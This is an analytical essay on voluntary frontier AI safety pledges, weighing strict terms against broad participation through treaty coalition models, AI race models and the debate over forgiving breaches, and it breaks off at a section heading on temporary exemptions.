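# Strict or Widely Signed: The Trade-off in Voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments

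## What is traded when a safety pledge is made easier to sign

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI. Since 2023 these companies, and the governments that deal with them, have signed several voluntary safety pledges. The signatories promise to test models for dangerous capabilities, guard them against theft, report incidents or hold back a model that fails its tests. Drafters must decide how much to ask. A demanding pledge may attract only the companies that were already careful, while an easy one may collect many signatures and change little. Drafters can also keep signatories from leaving by overlooking what they fail to do.

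Companies joined the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* in July 2023, September 2023 and July 2024. The first company safety frameworks appeared in September 2023, and governments issued the Bletchley Declaration on 1–2 November 2023. On 21 May 2024, governments issued the Seoul Declaration and companies made the pledge published by the UK government as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The European Commission published *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 10 July 2025. The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a White House accord, followed on 29 September 2026, and the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security on 9 November 2026.

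### Why anyone signs, and why signing is not enough

For a company, a voluntary measure has some advantages over a legal duty. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, mention that companies can try different ways of meeting an aim and follow one practice across countries whose laws differ. Signing can also make dealings with a regulator easier. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories of the EU code may rely on it to show that they meet the EU's AI Act, while companies that don't sign may face more requests for information and for access to their models. Developers also share a reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares a serious AI accident to Three Mile Island, the 1979 American nuclear accident, and argues that avoiding one would protect the whole industry's profits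 as well as the public.

Governments sign partly because no government can manage the problem alone. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch government, extends this point to companies and international organisations. Voluntary pledges also fill a gap while legislators disagree, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the September 2026 accord as such a stopgap.

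Safety is partly a public good, because it benefits people whether or not they helped to pay for it. Companies still have some incentive to provide it, since customers prefer products that work, and courts and regulators can punish a company whose products do harm. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) accept these incentives but think they are weaker for AI than for most industries. Buyers can hardly judge how risky a complex model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. A developer that delays a release for further tests therefore bears the full loss from the delay but receives only a fraction of the benefit. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the judgments of 272 experts, likewise describes a developer that slows down as bearing the competitive disadvantage while society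 at large gains the safety.

This creates a temptation to free ride, that is, to benefit from others' safety measures without taking any oneself. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that states face it too, since a country gains when other countries restrict dangerous capabilities but would rather keep its own.

Researchers disagree about how strong the temptation is. Askell and colleagues assume that being first to market brings at least a moderate advantage, but they concede that late entrants often do better. Researchers also disagree about whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by cutting corners whatever the others do. In an assurance game, each prefers to be careful if the others are, and cuts corners only out of fear that they will not be. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) leans towards the prisoner's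 dilemma but cites opposing work, including Katzke and Futerman's argument that a race to superintelligence is a problem of trust. If they are right, a pledge needs good evidence of what each member is doing more than it needs penalties.

### Stringency, participation and compliance

Stringency is how far a commitment requires a signatory to depart from what it would have done anyway. Participation is how many of the actors that matter have signed, weighted where needed by their share of the risk. Compliance is how fully signatories do what they pledged. Writers on treaties often call stringency "depth" and participation "breadth".

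Of these, stringency is the hardest to observe, because it depends on what a company would have done without the pledge. A severe-sounding promise is not stringent if the company would have done the same thing anyway. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies already took some of the steps in the September 2026 accord in some form or had promised them before. Differences in wording give a rough guide to stringency. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The evaluation organisation METR compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve described safeguards for models in use, but only eight set conditions for halting development.

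Drafters and overseers can relax a pledge in four ways, which public argument tends to run together.

Weak wording makes a pledge less stringent, even if signatories comply with every word of it. In the 2023 White House document, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", a promise that almost any company could keep without changing anything. A narrow scope has the same effect. Wang and colleagues record that the July 2023 version applied to models more powerful than the industry's current best, so a company some way behind could release a new model that the promises did not cover. The September version covered any model stronger than the company's own best.

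A company that signs only part of a text limits its participation without breaking any promise. In July 2025, xAI announced that it would sign only the safety and security chapter of the EU code, which has three chapters, as Reuters reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). xAI made fewer promises than other signatories, but it still has to show by other means that it meets the law on transparency and copyright.

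Deadlines and grace periods are less clear-cut. If signatories promise to do something from next January, they comply until then even if they do nothing, because the delay is one of the terms. The case is different when a duty already applies but the overseer holds off enforcing it. The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but enforcement was to begin only on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission added that if signatories failed to implement everything at once, it would not necessarily regard them as having broken the code and would consider them to be acting in good faith. A company could therefore fall short for a time and remain a signatory in good standing.

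The last way to make a pledge easier to sign is to forgive breaches, which means that the other signatories knowingly keep a member that has broken a promise in the group without penalty. The White House commitments are not an example of this, because nobody set up a mechanism to monitor them. Wang and colleagues later found public evidence for only 53% of the promised conduct, on average, but no overseer had weighed those shortfalls and decided to let them pass.

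Partial compliance means remaining a signatory while keeping only some promises, or keeping a promise late or in part. Forgiving a missed commitment tolerates partial compliance, as does allowing a grace period for a duty already in force. Weak wording, signing only part of a pledge and agreeing a start date in advance do not, because they limit what the company promises. The distinction matters because a company that promises ten tests and runs six does as much testing as one that promises six and runs them all, but its rivals and the public were counting on the other four.

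### A worked example

Suppose that ten developers matter and that all are equally dangerous. A strict pledge asks each member for 10 units of risk reduction. Four developers sign and keep 90% of it. A lenient pledge asks for 5 units; all ten sign and keep 60%. If the reductions add up, the total is stringency times members times compliance:

- strict: 10 × 4 × 0.9 = 36
- lenient: 5 × 10 × 0.6 = 30

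The strict pledge has the higher total. If compliance with the lenient pledge rises to 80%, however, its total becomes 40 and it moves ahead. The two totals are equal when compliance with the lenient pledge is 72%, so in this example it stays ahead with a compliance shortfall of a quarter but not a third.

Under the strict pledge, the four careful developers deliver 9 units each. If they move to the lenient pledge and match everyone else at 60%, they deliver 3 each, a loss of 24 units, and the six newcomers add only 18. If the four instead keep delivering 9 each under the lenient pledge, the total is 54, compared with 36 under the strict pledge and 30 if all ten deliver 3. The White House text allowed for this by letting companies make additional commitments of their own. But if Askell and colleagues are right about competitive pressure, it is doubtful that a company would keep up three times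 the effort of its competitors.

The figures are invented, and the example takes membership as given. In economists' coalition models, membership depends on how strict the agreement is, since members may leave if the requirements are too demanding.

### When the risks do not add up

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) that the amount of a public good need not be the sum of what people contribute. Under a weakest-link rule, it equals the smallest contribution. For example, a flood wall protects a town only up to the height of its lowest stretch. Under a best-shot rule, it equals the largest contribution.

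Some AI risks depend on the least careful developer. A person who wants help with a biological weapon will look for a model that gives it. If nine developers train their models to refuse and the tenth does not, the nine may have done little more than inconvenience the attacker. Decisions to release a risky model can work similarly, even among well-meaning developers. Each judges the danger imperfectly and the most optimistic one goes ahead, so a mistake becomes more likely as more developers judge separately. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* discusses this under its usual name, the unilateralist's curse.

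With accidents, unlike attacks, one developer's precautions can reduce the total risk even if others take none. Suppose that each of ten developers has an independent 1% chance per year of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 9.6%. If four developers eliminate their own risk, it falls to about 5.9%, even if the other six remain careless. So the fact that any one developer could cause a catastrophe does not mean that a single holdout makes everyone else's care useless. That follows only when harm comes through the least careful developer, as it does when an attacker can choose among models.

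Other risks depend mainly on the most capable developer. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a chance of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. That chance depends on how far ahead of safety research the leader is, and the other firm's capability doesn't affect it. Under these assumptions, a pledge that binds the leader covers most of the danger, even if few other firms sign.

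The choice of rule changes the answer to the worked example. The figures below are based on the assumptions that all members of a pledge comply equally, that developers outside it do nothing extra, and that the leader has signed.

| What determines safety | Strict pledge, 4 members at 90% | Lenient pledge, 10 members at 60% | Lenient pledge, 10 members at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of all efforts | 36 | 30 | 40 |
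| The least careful developer | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| The leading developer | 9 | 3 | 4 |

If protection depends on the least careful developer, the strict pledge achieves nothing, because six developers remain outside it. The lenient pledge provides its 3 units of protection only if all members fall short equally. An average of 60% could also mean that six members keep the whole pledge and four ignore it, in which case protection is again zero. Wang and colleagues found a similarly uneven pattern when they scored companies on the White House promise to secure model weights (the files that contain a trained model). The mean score was 17%, but eleven of sixteen companies scored zero.

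Where the leader's choices determine the outcome, the strict pledge is far better, but its advantage may not last. In one equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh describe, a leader far enough above the safety line pauses while the firm behind keeps racing until it catches up. If that firm hasn't signed the pledge and goes on to overtake the leader, its refusal to sign matters a great deal, because it is now the leader.

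### Two opposed answers

One approach is to set lenient terms to keep every developer in, then tighten them later. A developer that signs has publicly accepted that safety is its responsibility, and others can ask more of it the next year, whereas one that stays out has no pledge to answer for and can take business from signatories. Duball reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the September 2026 accord in this spirit, telling reporters "this is a start". The accord left open the possibility of turning its steps into law. The EU code has a more definite route, since the Commission's AI Office has undertaken to review it at least every two years and to invite signatories to sign each update. But signatories may withdraw from the code at any time, so each tightening risks losing developers that joined because the early terms were lenient.

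The other answer is to keep the pledge strict and accept fewer signatories. On this view, a pledge that everyone can sign mostly certifies what companies were already doing, and it may do harm by making the problem look solved. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the November 2026 Paris text lacks teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, although its signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. If a few companies keep a strict pledge, they at least show that it is feasible, which gives legislators a standard to impose on the rest. Until legislators impose it, the other companies remain free to sell what the signatories have agreed to withhold.

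## Models of how strict an agreement can be before members leave

The number of companies that will stay in a strict pledge depends on what each would gain by leaving. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1990s, usually for countries that share the climate or the ozone layer. No court can make a country join an environmental treaty or stay in one, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must prefer to keep it. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, built two models of such treaties, and both gave pessimistic results. Finus and Maus (2008), in *Modesty May Pay!*, reviewed the work that followed and found the same pattern, in which stable groups of countries achieve least where cooperation would be worth most.

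### Joining first, then choosing effort

The standard model has two stages. In the first, each country decides whether to join without knowing what the others will do. In the second, countries choose how much effort to make, such as how far to cut emissions. Members choose the efforts that maximise their combined payoff, while each outsider maximises its own. Economists solve the second stage first, for every possible number of members, then use those payoffs to work out which countries would join.

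A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. For a coalition of five, the first condition compares a member's payoff with the payoff of an outsider to a coalition of four, because the remaining four would choose their effort levels again after a member left.

Large coalitions are unstable because their members gain by leaving. Each member considers how its effort benefits the others, so every new member leads the rest to do more. An outsider gets the same benefits without making the same effort, so the reward for leaving grows with the size of the group. In a common version of the model, no coalition of more than three countries is stable, however many countries there are. Harstad and Kessler (2024) use this version as their benchmark in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*.

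### Ten players

A small example with ten players shows why the limit is three. Each player's payoff is the group's total effort minus half the square of the player's own effort. A unit of effort adds 1 to every player's payoff, but the deduction for the player who makes it grows with each further unit.

A player acting alone stops at 1 unit, where the next bit of effort would cost it more than it gets back. In a coalition of *m* players, a unit of effort is worth *m* to the members together, so each supplies *m* units. Outsiders still supply 1. The payoffs are then:

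- member of a coalition of *m*: *m*²/2 − *m* + 10
- outsider beside a coalition of *m*: *m*² − *m* + 9.5

If all ten cooperate, each supplies 10 and receives 50. If one player leaves, the other nine supply 9 each and the player that left receives 81.5, so it is better off leaving. In a coalition of four, a member receives 14 and would receive 15.5 outside. In a coalition of three, both payoffs are 11.5, so no member gains by leaving. In general, staying is at least as good as leaving only when (*m* − 1)(*m* − 3) is zero or less, which rules out every coalition larger than three.

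The three members supply 3 each and the seven outsiders 1 each, for a total of 16, compared with 10 without any agreement and 100 with full cooperation. The ten players' payoffs add up to 95 without an agreement, 143 with the stable coalition and 500 with full cooperation, so the coalition achieves about an eighth of the possible gain.

### Asking for less

Finus and Maus changed the assumption that members maximise their joint payoff. In their model, members aim for a fixed fraction of the effort that would do so. Finus (2004) gives the reasoning in an earlier working paper, *Modesty Pays*. At the joint optimum, a slight relaxation of the terms barely reduces members' payoffs, because they save nearly as much in effort as they lose in benefits. An outsider saves no effort, so nothing offsets its loss. Relaxing the terms therefore hurts free riders more than members, which makes staying relatively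 more attractive.

In the coalition of four, a member gets 14 by staying and 15.5 by leaving when the agreement is at full ambition. At 75% of the joint optimum, it gets 13.5 by staying and 13.25 by leaving, so the fourth member stays. Finus proves that, for a broad class of payoffs with identical countries, lowering ambition from 100% to 75% never makes the stable coalition smaller.

The next table continues the ten-player example. The share is the fraction of the joint optimum that members supply, and the optimum depends on the number of members.

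| Share of the joint optimum | Members who stay | Effort per member | Total effort | Sum of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 3 | 16 | 143 |
| 75% | 4 | 3 | 18 | 159 |
| 50% | 6 | 3 | 22 | 191 |
| 40% | 8 | 3.2 | 27.6 | 234 |
| 35% | 10 | 3.5 | 35 | 289 |
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 20 | 180 |

At 35%, all ten players stay and the total is more than twice what the strict coalition achieves. Effort per member hardly changes between the first row and the fifth, because a higher share drives members out until those who remain work about as hard as they would have under the lenient terms. Once everyone is inside, relaxing the terms further only lowers the total, as the last row shows. The lenient agreement still achieves a higher total than the strict one as long as the ten members supply more than 1.6 units each.

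Barrett reached a similar view in *Consensus Treaties* (2002). In his model, countries first require everyone to take part, then choose the level of effort that is best for all of them within that limit. He concluded that they will often do better with a "broad but shallow" treaty than a "narrow but deep" one, although the result relies on a somewhat weaker test of rationality than economists usually apply. In the ten-player example, the highest share that keeps everyone in is just over 35%.

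That ceiling is a problem for any plan to sign up every developer on easy terms and tighten them later. Once ten players have joined at 35%, moving together to 100% would raise each player's payoff from about 29 to 50. But any share above the ceiling makes leaving profitable again. Players who expect the terms to tighten may also decline to join. For the tightening to work, something else has to change, such as how much a player loses by leaving.

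### What holds the lenient agreement together

The ten-member agreement barely survives, because a player that leaves ends up only 0.025 worse off. It cuts its effort from 3.5 to 1 and saves 5.625 in costs. The other nine then recalculate their joint optimum and cut their efforts from 3.5 to 3.15 each. Total effort falls by 5.65, with 2.5 coming from the leaver and a combined 3.15 from the others.

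Without that reaction the agreement would collapse. If the pledge were fixed at 3.5 units each and the remaining nine kept to it after one player left, the leaver's payoff would rise from 28.875 to 32. A player gains (*s* − 1)²/2 by leaving any fixed standard *s* above 1. The gain is small when the standard is only just above what players would do anyway, but it rises from 0.5 at a standard of 2 to 40.5 at a standard of 10.

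An AI pledge that lists the tests each company must run sets a fixed standard, because the list doesn't get shorter when a signatory leaves. Companies can make their obligations respond to departures by using a conditional commitment, a promise that applies only if named others make or keep a comparable promise.

A minimum participation clause, under which an agreement binds nobody until a stated number of parties has joined, is a more drastic version of the same idea. Finus notes that almost all environmental treaties have one and cites work by Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice showing that it can make treaties more successful. If the clause requires all ten players, and the agreement also lapses when anyone leaves, even full cooperation is stable, because a player that leaves brings everyone back to 1 unit and cuts its own payoff from 50 to 9.5.

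Players may not believe the threat. If one player left, the other nine could ignore the clause and continue at 9 units each, which would give them 41.5 apiece instead of 9.5. A player that expects them to do so will leave. Lower thresholds create a different problem, because every player would prefer to be an outsider. With a clause requiring seven members, each member receives 27.5, while each of the three outsiders receives 51.5. Experimenters have tested such clauses in laboratory games.

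Other writers add a penalty for staying outside. Some assume that outsiders lose reputation, and others link the treaty to a benefit reserved for members, such as a trade agreement. Finus objects that the reputation models come close to assuming their conclusion, and that excluding a country from a trade agreement for not signing an environmental one is hard in practice.

Harstad and Kessler found a reason why a fixed standard might hold after all. Governments often want their successors to protect the environment more than the successors will want to. A treaty lets today's government bind the next one, so it has value even if it doesn't change what other countries do. The effect depends on how much of the benefit stays in the country that makes the effort. Suppose a government's bias towards the present leads it to give future costs and benefits 80% of the weight it otherwise would. The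 largest stable coalition then rises from three countries to eight if each country's effort helps every other country a tenth as much as itself, but stays at three if the effort helps all countries equally. An AI company's leaders might likewise sign a pledge to bind later managers, but in this model that motive would support a large group only if the precautions mainly protected the company itself.

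### Developers who can commit, refuse or cheat

In the treaty models, a member either keeps the agreement or openly leaves. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) includes a third option, in which AI developers promise safety and then ignore the promise.

In one model, two developers race over many rounds for a large prize. A developer that takes precautions loses some of its payoff in each round and moves at speed 1. One that skips them avoids that loss and moves faster, at speed 1.5 in the main example, but if it wins, it may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. At speed 1.5, the outcome depends on the probability of disaster. Below about 33%, both developers do better by skipping precautions. Above about 78%, developers come to take precautions without outside pressure. Between those values they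 face a dilemma, because both would do better if both took precautions, but the strategy of skipping them spreads.

Before racing, the two can agree to be safe, and the commitment stands only if both accept. The model includes five strategies:

- commit, keep the promise and punish a partner that breaks it
- commit and keep the promise, but leave punishment to others
- take precautions without committing
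- refuse openly and skip precautions
- commit and cheat

Developers that use either of the first two strategies skip precautions when the other side refuses to commit. Punishment slows the cheater down. It also slows the honest developer if that developer imposes it, but not if an institution does. Han and colleagues then simulated a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most.

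Commitments helped most in the lower part of the dilemma range. There, developers that committed and punished cheaters came to dominate, partly because they raced just as hard against developers that openly refused to commit, which therefore could not exploit them. The result was best when the punisher lost only 0.3 of speed for every 1 that the cheater lost. When both lost the same amount, some cheaters survived. Punishment by an institution gave similar results, though smaller penalties worked less well in the dilemma range.

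The researchers also compared this arrangement with one that punishes all unsafe conduct, even by developers who have promised nothing. Blanket punishment suppressed risk-taking even in low-risk races, where risk-taking is beneficial in the model. Voluntary commitments avoided this because developers who openly refused to commit faced no penalty. The arrangement therefore lets developers stay out but punishes those who break their promises, unlike agreements that keep members by overlooking violations.

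Two assumptions limit how far this applies to a pledge among frontier developers. In the model, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If it also harms rivals or the public, the range in which carelessness is harmless to others shrinks and may disappear, and so does much of the case for leaving alone developers that openly refuse to commit. Each race in the model also involves only two developers. Han and colleagues expect broadly the same results with more, but a company that sells one AI model to the whole market can't be careful towards eight rivals and careless towards a ninth. It has to decide whether one rival's refusal releases it from its promise to everyone.

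### When restraint hands the market to a rival

The limit of three members looks less discouraging if only a few companies matter. With three players instead of ten, the strict coalition in the example above includes everybody. But the treaty models leave out AI companies' main worry, which is that a developer outside the pledge can take customers from rivals that signed it. Outsiders in those models benefit from the members' effort but take nothing else from them.

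Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts that gain at the centre. Three developers each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A larger share brings a developer sooner to AI that surpasses human experts and improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. It also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the value of all three companies. Gan sets the numbers so that racing developers spend 50% of their computing power on such research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. He then compares restraint by one developer with a rule for all three:

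| Research share after the cut | Catastrophe risk if one developer cuts | Catastrophe risk if all three cut |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% |

The last row is the share that would maximise the three companies' joint payoff. When one developer adopts it alone, its rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the world gets 27% of the benefit that a common rule would bring. The risk is lower under a far milder rule that puts all three at 10% than when one developer almost stops. This is the closest Gan's model comes to comparing stringency with participation, and the result favours participation.

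Gan concludes, however, that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. In a race, a developer will accept another month's delay only if it cuts the accumulated hazard 33 times as much as the developers would require if they decided together, so each would gain by going faster than the jointly chosen pace. Pledges on safety work can also speed up the race. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every developer devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the racing developers respond by raising their research share to 75%. Catastrophe risk still falls, to 53.6%, but the faster race offsets part of the reduction.

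Gan describes the figures as illustrative. The 75% starting risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

In the ten-player example, a player loses only 0.025 by leaving an agreement set at 35%, so almost any racing gain, meaning extra profit from leaving, breaks up the group. If the gain is worth 1 unit, the highest share that keeps all ten inside falls to about 27%. If it is worth more than about 1.3 units, no share keeps all ten inside. Leniency helps more if the gain shrinks as the pledge becomes easier, which is plausible because members then give up less speed.

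Fudenberg and Koh's model gives more reason for hope because its firms can watch each other and respond. Each firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. Suppose that the first effect is twice as strong as the second, that safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, and that running ahead of safety research carries a constant hazard rate. If that rate is below 0.5 per unit of time, two firms that are level with each other cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above 1, a firm would slow down even against a rival that always races. Between 0.5 and 1, the firms could sustain either racing or a safe pace, and the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. A pledge can do most in this middle range, which is an assurance game, because it gives both firms a reason to expect restraint.

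In that range, the threat of a permanent race after any departure can keep firms at the safe pace. Neither firm would gain by abandoning that race alone, so Fudenberg and Koh count the threat as credible. But both firms might prefer to forgive the breach and slow down again. Barrett's second model of 1994 excluded such threats by requiring that a punishment survive renegotiation, which is one reason his conclusions are gloomier. The argument over tolerating breaches is also mainly about whether members should be able to forgive.

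*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a near winner-takes-all race in which two players deploy too early even though both fear catastrophe. This happens because each player fully counts its own loss from a catastrophe but ignores the other's.

### Unequal developers and hidden breaches

Most of these models treat all players as identical. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) instead models a leading state and a lagging one, each choosing whether to race to superintelligence or pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both states pause if they fear catastrophe enough. If they fear it too little, both race, especially when they are nearly level. There are two cases between these extremes. In the first, each state would pause if it trusted the other to do so. In the second, the leader pauses because it is likely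 to win anyway, while the laggard races for a small chance of overtaking. More trust would not help in the second case, because the laggard prefers to race even when it is certain that the leader has paused. A joint pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller.

Inequality can also affect how precisely drafters write an agreement. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Kassab and Zaki (2020) modelled treaty talks between countries that differ in their ability to carry out their promises, where each country knows only its own ability. When most countries have strong institutions, precise terms can attract many members. When abilities are mostly weak or spread evenly from weak to strong, drafters must choose between a precise treaty with few members and a vague one with more members and less effect.

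Hidden breaches are a greater threat to the lenient agreement than open departures. In the ten-player example, a member that leaves the 35% agreement loses 0.025 because the others react. A member that stays but secretly cuts its effort from 3.5 to 1 gains 3.125. Fudenberg and Koh examine the same problem by letting firms see a rival's progress only when it deploys a model. A longer delay in seeing that progress lets a cheating firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond. In the middle range of danger, firms can't sustain the safe pace if the delay exceeds a certain length. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

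Verification may not help at every stage of the race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concludes that verification would probably make an agreement more stable, because a defector would find it harder to build a large lead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* agrees that verification slows the race during development but finds that it adds instability near the end, when one side may make a final dash. Verification also costs money to set up. According to *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), violations are easier to spot when there are few developers, but each deal still requires the parties to negotiate terms, protect trade secrets and build a system of checks.

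Kassab and Zaki, drawing on a 2008 review by Finus, note that models of participation generally assume that every member does what it promised, while models of compliance take the membership as given. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) combines participation, compliance and the restarting of a race in one game between countries, but it fixes the countries' payoffs in advance and leaves out renegotiation and repeated renewal. The modest agreement of Finus and Maus has weak terms that everyone keeps. Ten players that each promised 10 units and delivered 3.5 would produce the same total of 35, but Finus and Maus's model doesn't show whether the players would keep delivering 3.5 after seeing one another fall short.

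## Arguments for and against forgiving breaches

When a member of an agreement breaks its terms, the others can punish it, help it comply or let the breach pass. Scholars of international relations have argued about this choice since the early 1990s. They write about governments, but much of the argument depends on why members break promises and whether anyone notices, and both matter for AI developers too.

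### The case for patience

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that governments seldom set out to break a treaty. Realists, by contrast, hold that states keep promises only while it suits them. Chayes and Chayes think that no statistics could prove either view, and they adopt theirs because it is more useful for improving compliance, though they also give reasons to find it plausible. Governments negotiate treaties for years and need not sign one that conflicts with their interests. Once a rule exists, officials tend to follow it, since weighing the pros and cons afresh each time would be slow and expensive. Governments also take great care over the wording of treaties, which would make little sense if they felt free to ignore the treaties.

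Chayes and Chayes offer three other explanations for most breaches:

- Treaty language is often ambiguous, so parties can honestly disagree about what it requires.
- Some governments lack the means to comply. A government may promise to cut sulphur emissions, but it needs laws, expertise and money to make power stations and drivers emit less.
- Large economic changes take time, so a party may look like a violator when it is only partway there.

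Chayes and Chayes treat ambiguity and incapacity as defences for a breach, but only when the party has acted in good faith. They propose better procedures for settling disputes to deal with ambiguity, and money and technical advice to deal with incapacity. If each party's conduct is visible, governments have to explain their shortfalls, which over time brings their policies closer to what they promised. Sanctions are costly and hard to organise, and Chayes and Chayes doubt that they work well.

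On this view, an agreement can succeed without full compliance. Chayes and Chayes compare such an agreement to the speed limit on American highways, where drivers average perhaps ten miles an hour over it and the police leave most of them alone. The acceptable shortfall depends on how heavily other parties rely on the promise. The parties settle the amount by political bargaining because nobody can calculate it.

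Their tolerance has limits, because they think an agreement may collapse once breaches reach a certain level, or after one flagrant breach by a major party. In 1989, members of the convention on trade in endangered species banned the ivory trade. Japan had a legal right to opt out, but the United States and several European countries pressed it to accept the ban, which would have meant little if so large a buyer had stayed outside. The Soviet Union clearly broke the 1972 treaty on anti-missile defences with a radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The United States stayed in the treaty but protested for years and made progress on arms control depend on a solution, until the Soviet Union agreed to remove the radar.

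Some of these excuses suit AI developers better than others. Chayes and Chayes observe that any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but it may be unable to fulfill a duty that requires action. By the same reasoning, a company can always hold back a model, so incapacity can't excuse it for releasing one that failed its tests. Incapacity is a better excuse for missing a dangerous capability that the company had promised to detect, because reliable tests for it may not exist.

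### What a clean record can show

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) call this approach the managerial school because its members treat a breach as a problem to manage rather than an offence to punish. Downs et al. accept that treaty compliance is generally high and punishment rare, but they think governments comply mainly because most treaties require little more than the governments would have done anyway.

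They illustrate the point with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals harms school orchestras. She counts the mistakes at concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and in one that has made no cuts. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched to easier music.

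Treaties have the same selection problem. Governments avoid treaties they expect to break, so their good compliance record is weak evidence of how they would behave under stricter ones. To interpret that record, a researcher has to know how strict each treaty was. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating this from how states were behaving when they signed, or from the trend before then.

Arms control provides some support for Downs and colleagues' theory. The SALT II treaty was easy to keep because it allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to increase their nuclear weapons by 50–70%. The later START agreement is harder for the theory to explain, since it cut warheads by 40% with no provision for punishment. Downs and colleagues hesitate to count it as deep cooperation because the Soviet system that had built the weapons no longer existed. Their hesitation is reasonable, but it makes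 the theory hard to refute, since large political changes often accompany ambitious treaties.

The same caution applies to AI pledges. A poor record also doesn't prove that a pledge was demanding. Public evidence of compliance covers only about half of what companies promised the White House, even though some of those promises were easy to keep.

### How much enforcement a deeper agreement needs

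Downs and colleagues also built a model of two countries that would each charge a 100% tariff without a treaty. A country that breaks the treaty gains for one period, then the other retaliates for a set time. Deeper tariff cuts raise the gain from cheating faster than they raise the value of the treaty, so deterrence requires longer retaliation. Two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation can't deter it when the cut is more than about 37%.

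The ten-player example follows a similar pattern. Suppose that each player promises *s* units of effort, and that if the others notice a breach, everyone falls back to 1 unit for two periods. A player that cheats for one period gains (*s* − 1)²/2. Each period of retaliation then costs it (*s* − 1)(19 − *s*)/2. If players value each period at 95% of the one before, two periods of retaliation count as about 1.85, and cheating does not pay when:

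chance of detection × 1.85 ≥ (*s* − 1)/(19 − *s*)

A lenient pledge can survive with much weaker monitoring than a strict one. A 9% chance of detection is enough to sustain a promise of 3.5 units, but a promise of 10 units requires at least a 54% chance.

Retaliation of this kind has a drawback for a safety pledge: if one of ten companies broke the pledge, the other nine would drop their precautions to punish it. The managerial school objects more generally that retaliation can harm members that have kept their promises. A penalty aimed only at the offender avoids this problem.

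Both schools cite research on oil tankers by the political scientist Ronald Mitchell. From 1954, treaties limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but nobody could easily measure it, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit. In 1978, governments began to require new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which keep oil out of the discharged water. Compliance was almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive. Chayes and Chayes emphasise that officials could easily check for the tanks. Downs and colleagues emphasise that ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and that each day of detention cost its operator about $20,000. The new system combined easier checks with stronger penalties, so the case can't show whether easier checks alone would have been enough. It does suggest that drafters should prefer promises that an outsider can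 verify.

Help and advice do little about deliberate breaches, of which Downs and colleagues give several examples. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, the United States built two aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%. Both countries could have built smaller ships. Rich countries also broke fishing agreements they could have enforced, because they saw little reason to restrain their own crews while others ignored the rules. Downs and colleagues present these cases as counterexamples and do not claim they are typical. Neither school has counted how many breaches are deliberate, so we don't know how often forgiveness would be a mistake.

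### Paying for a temporary exemption

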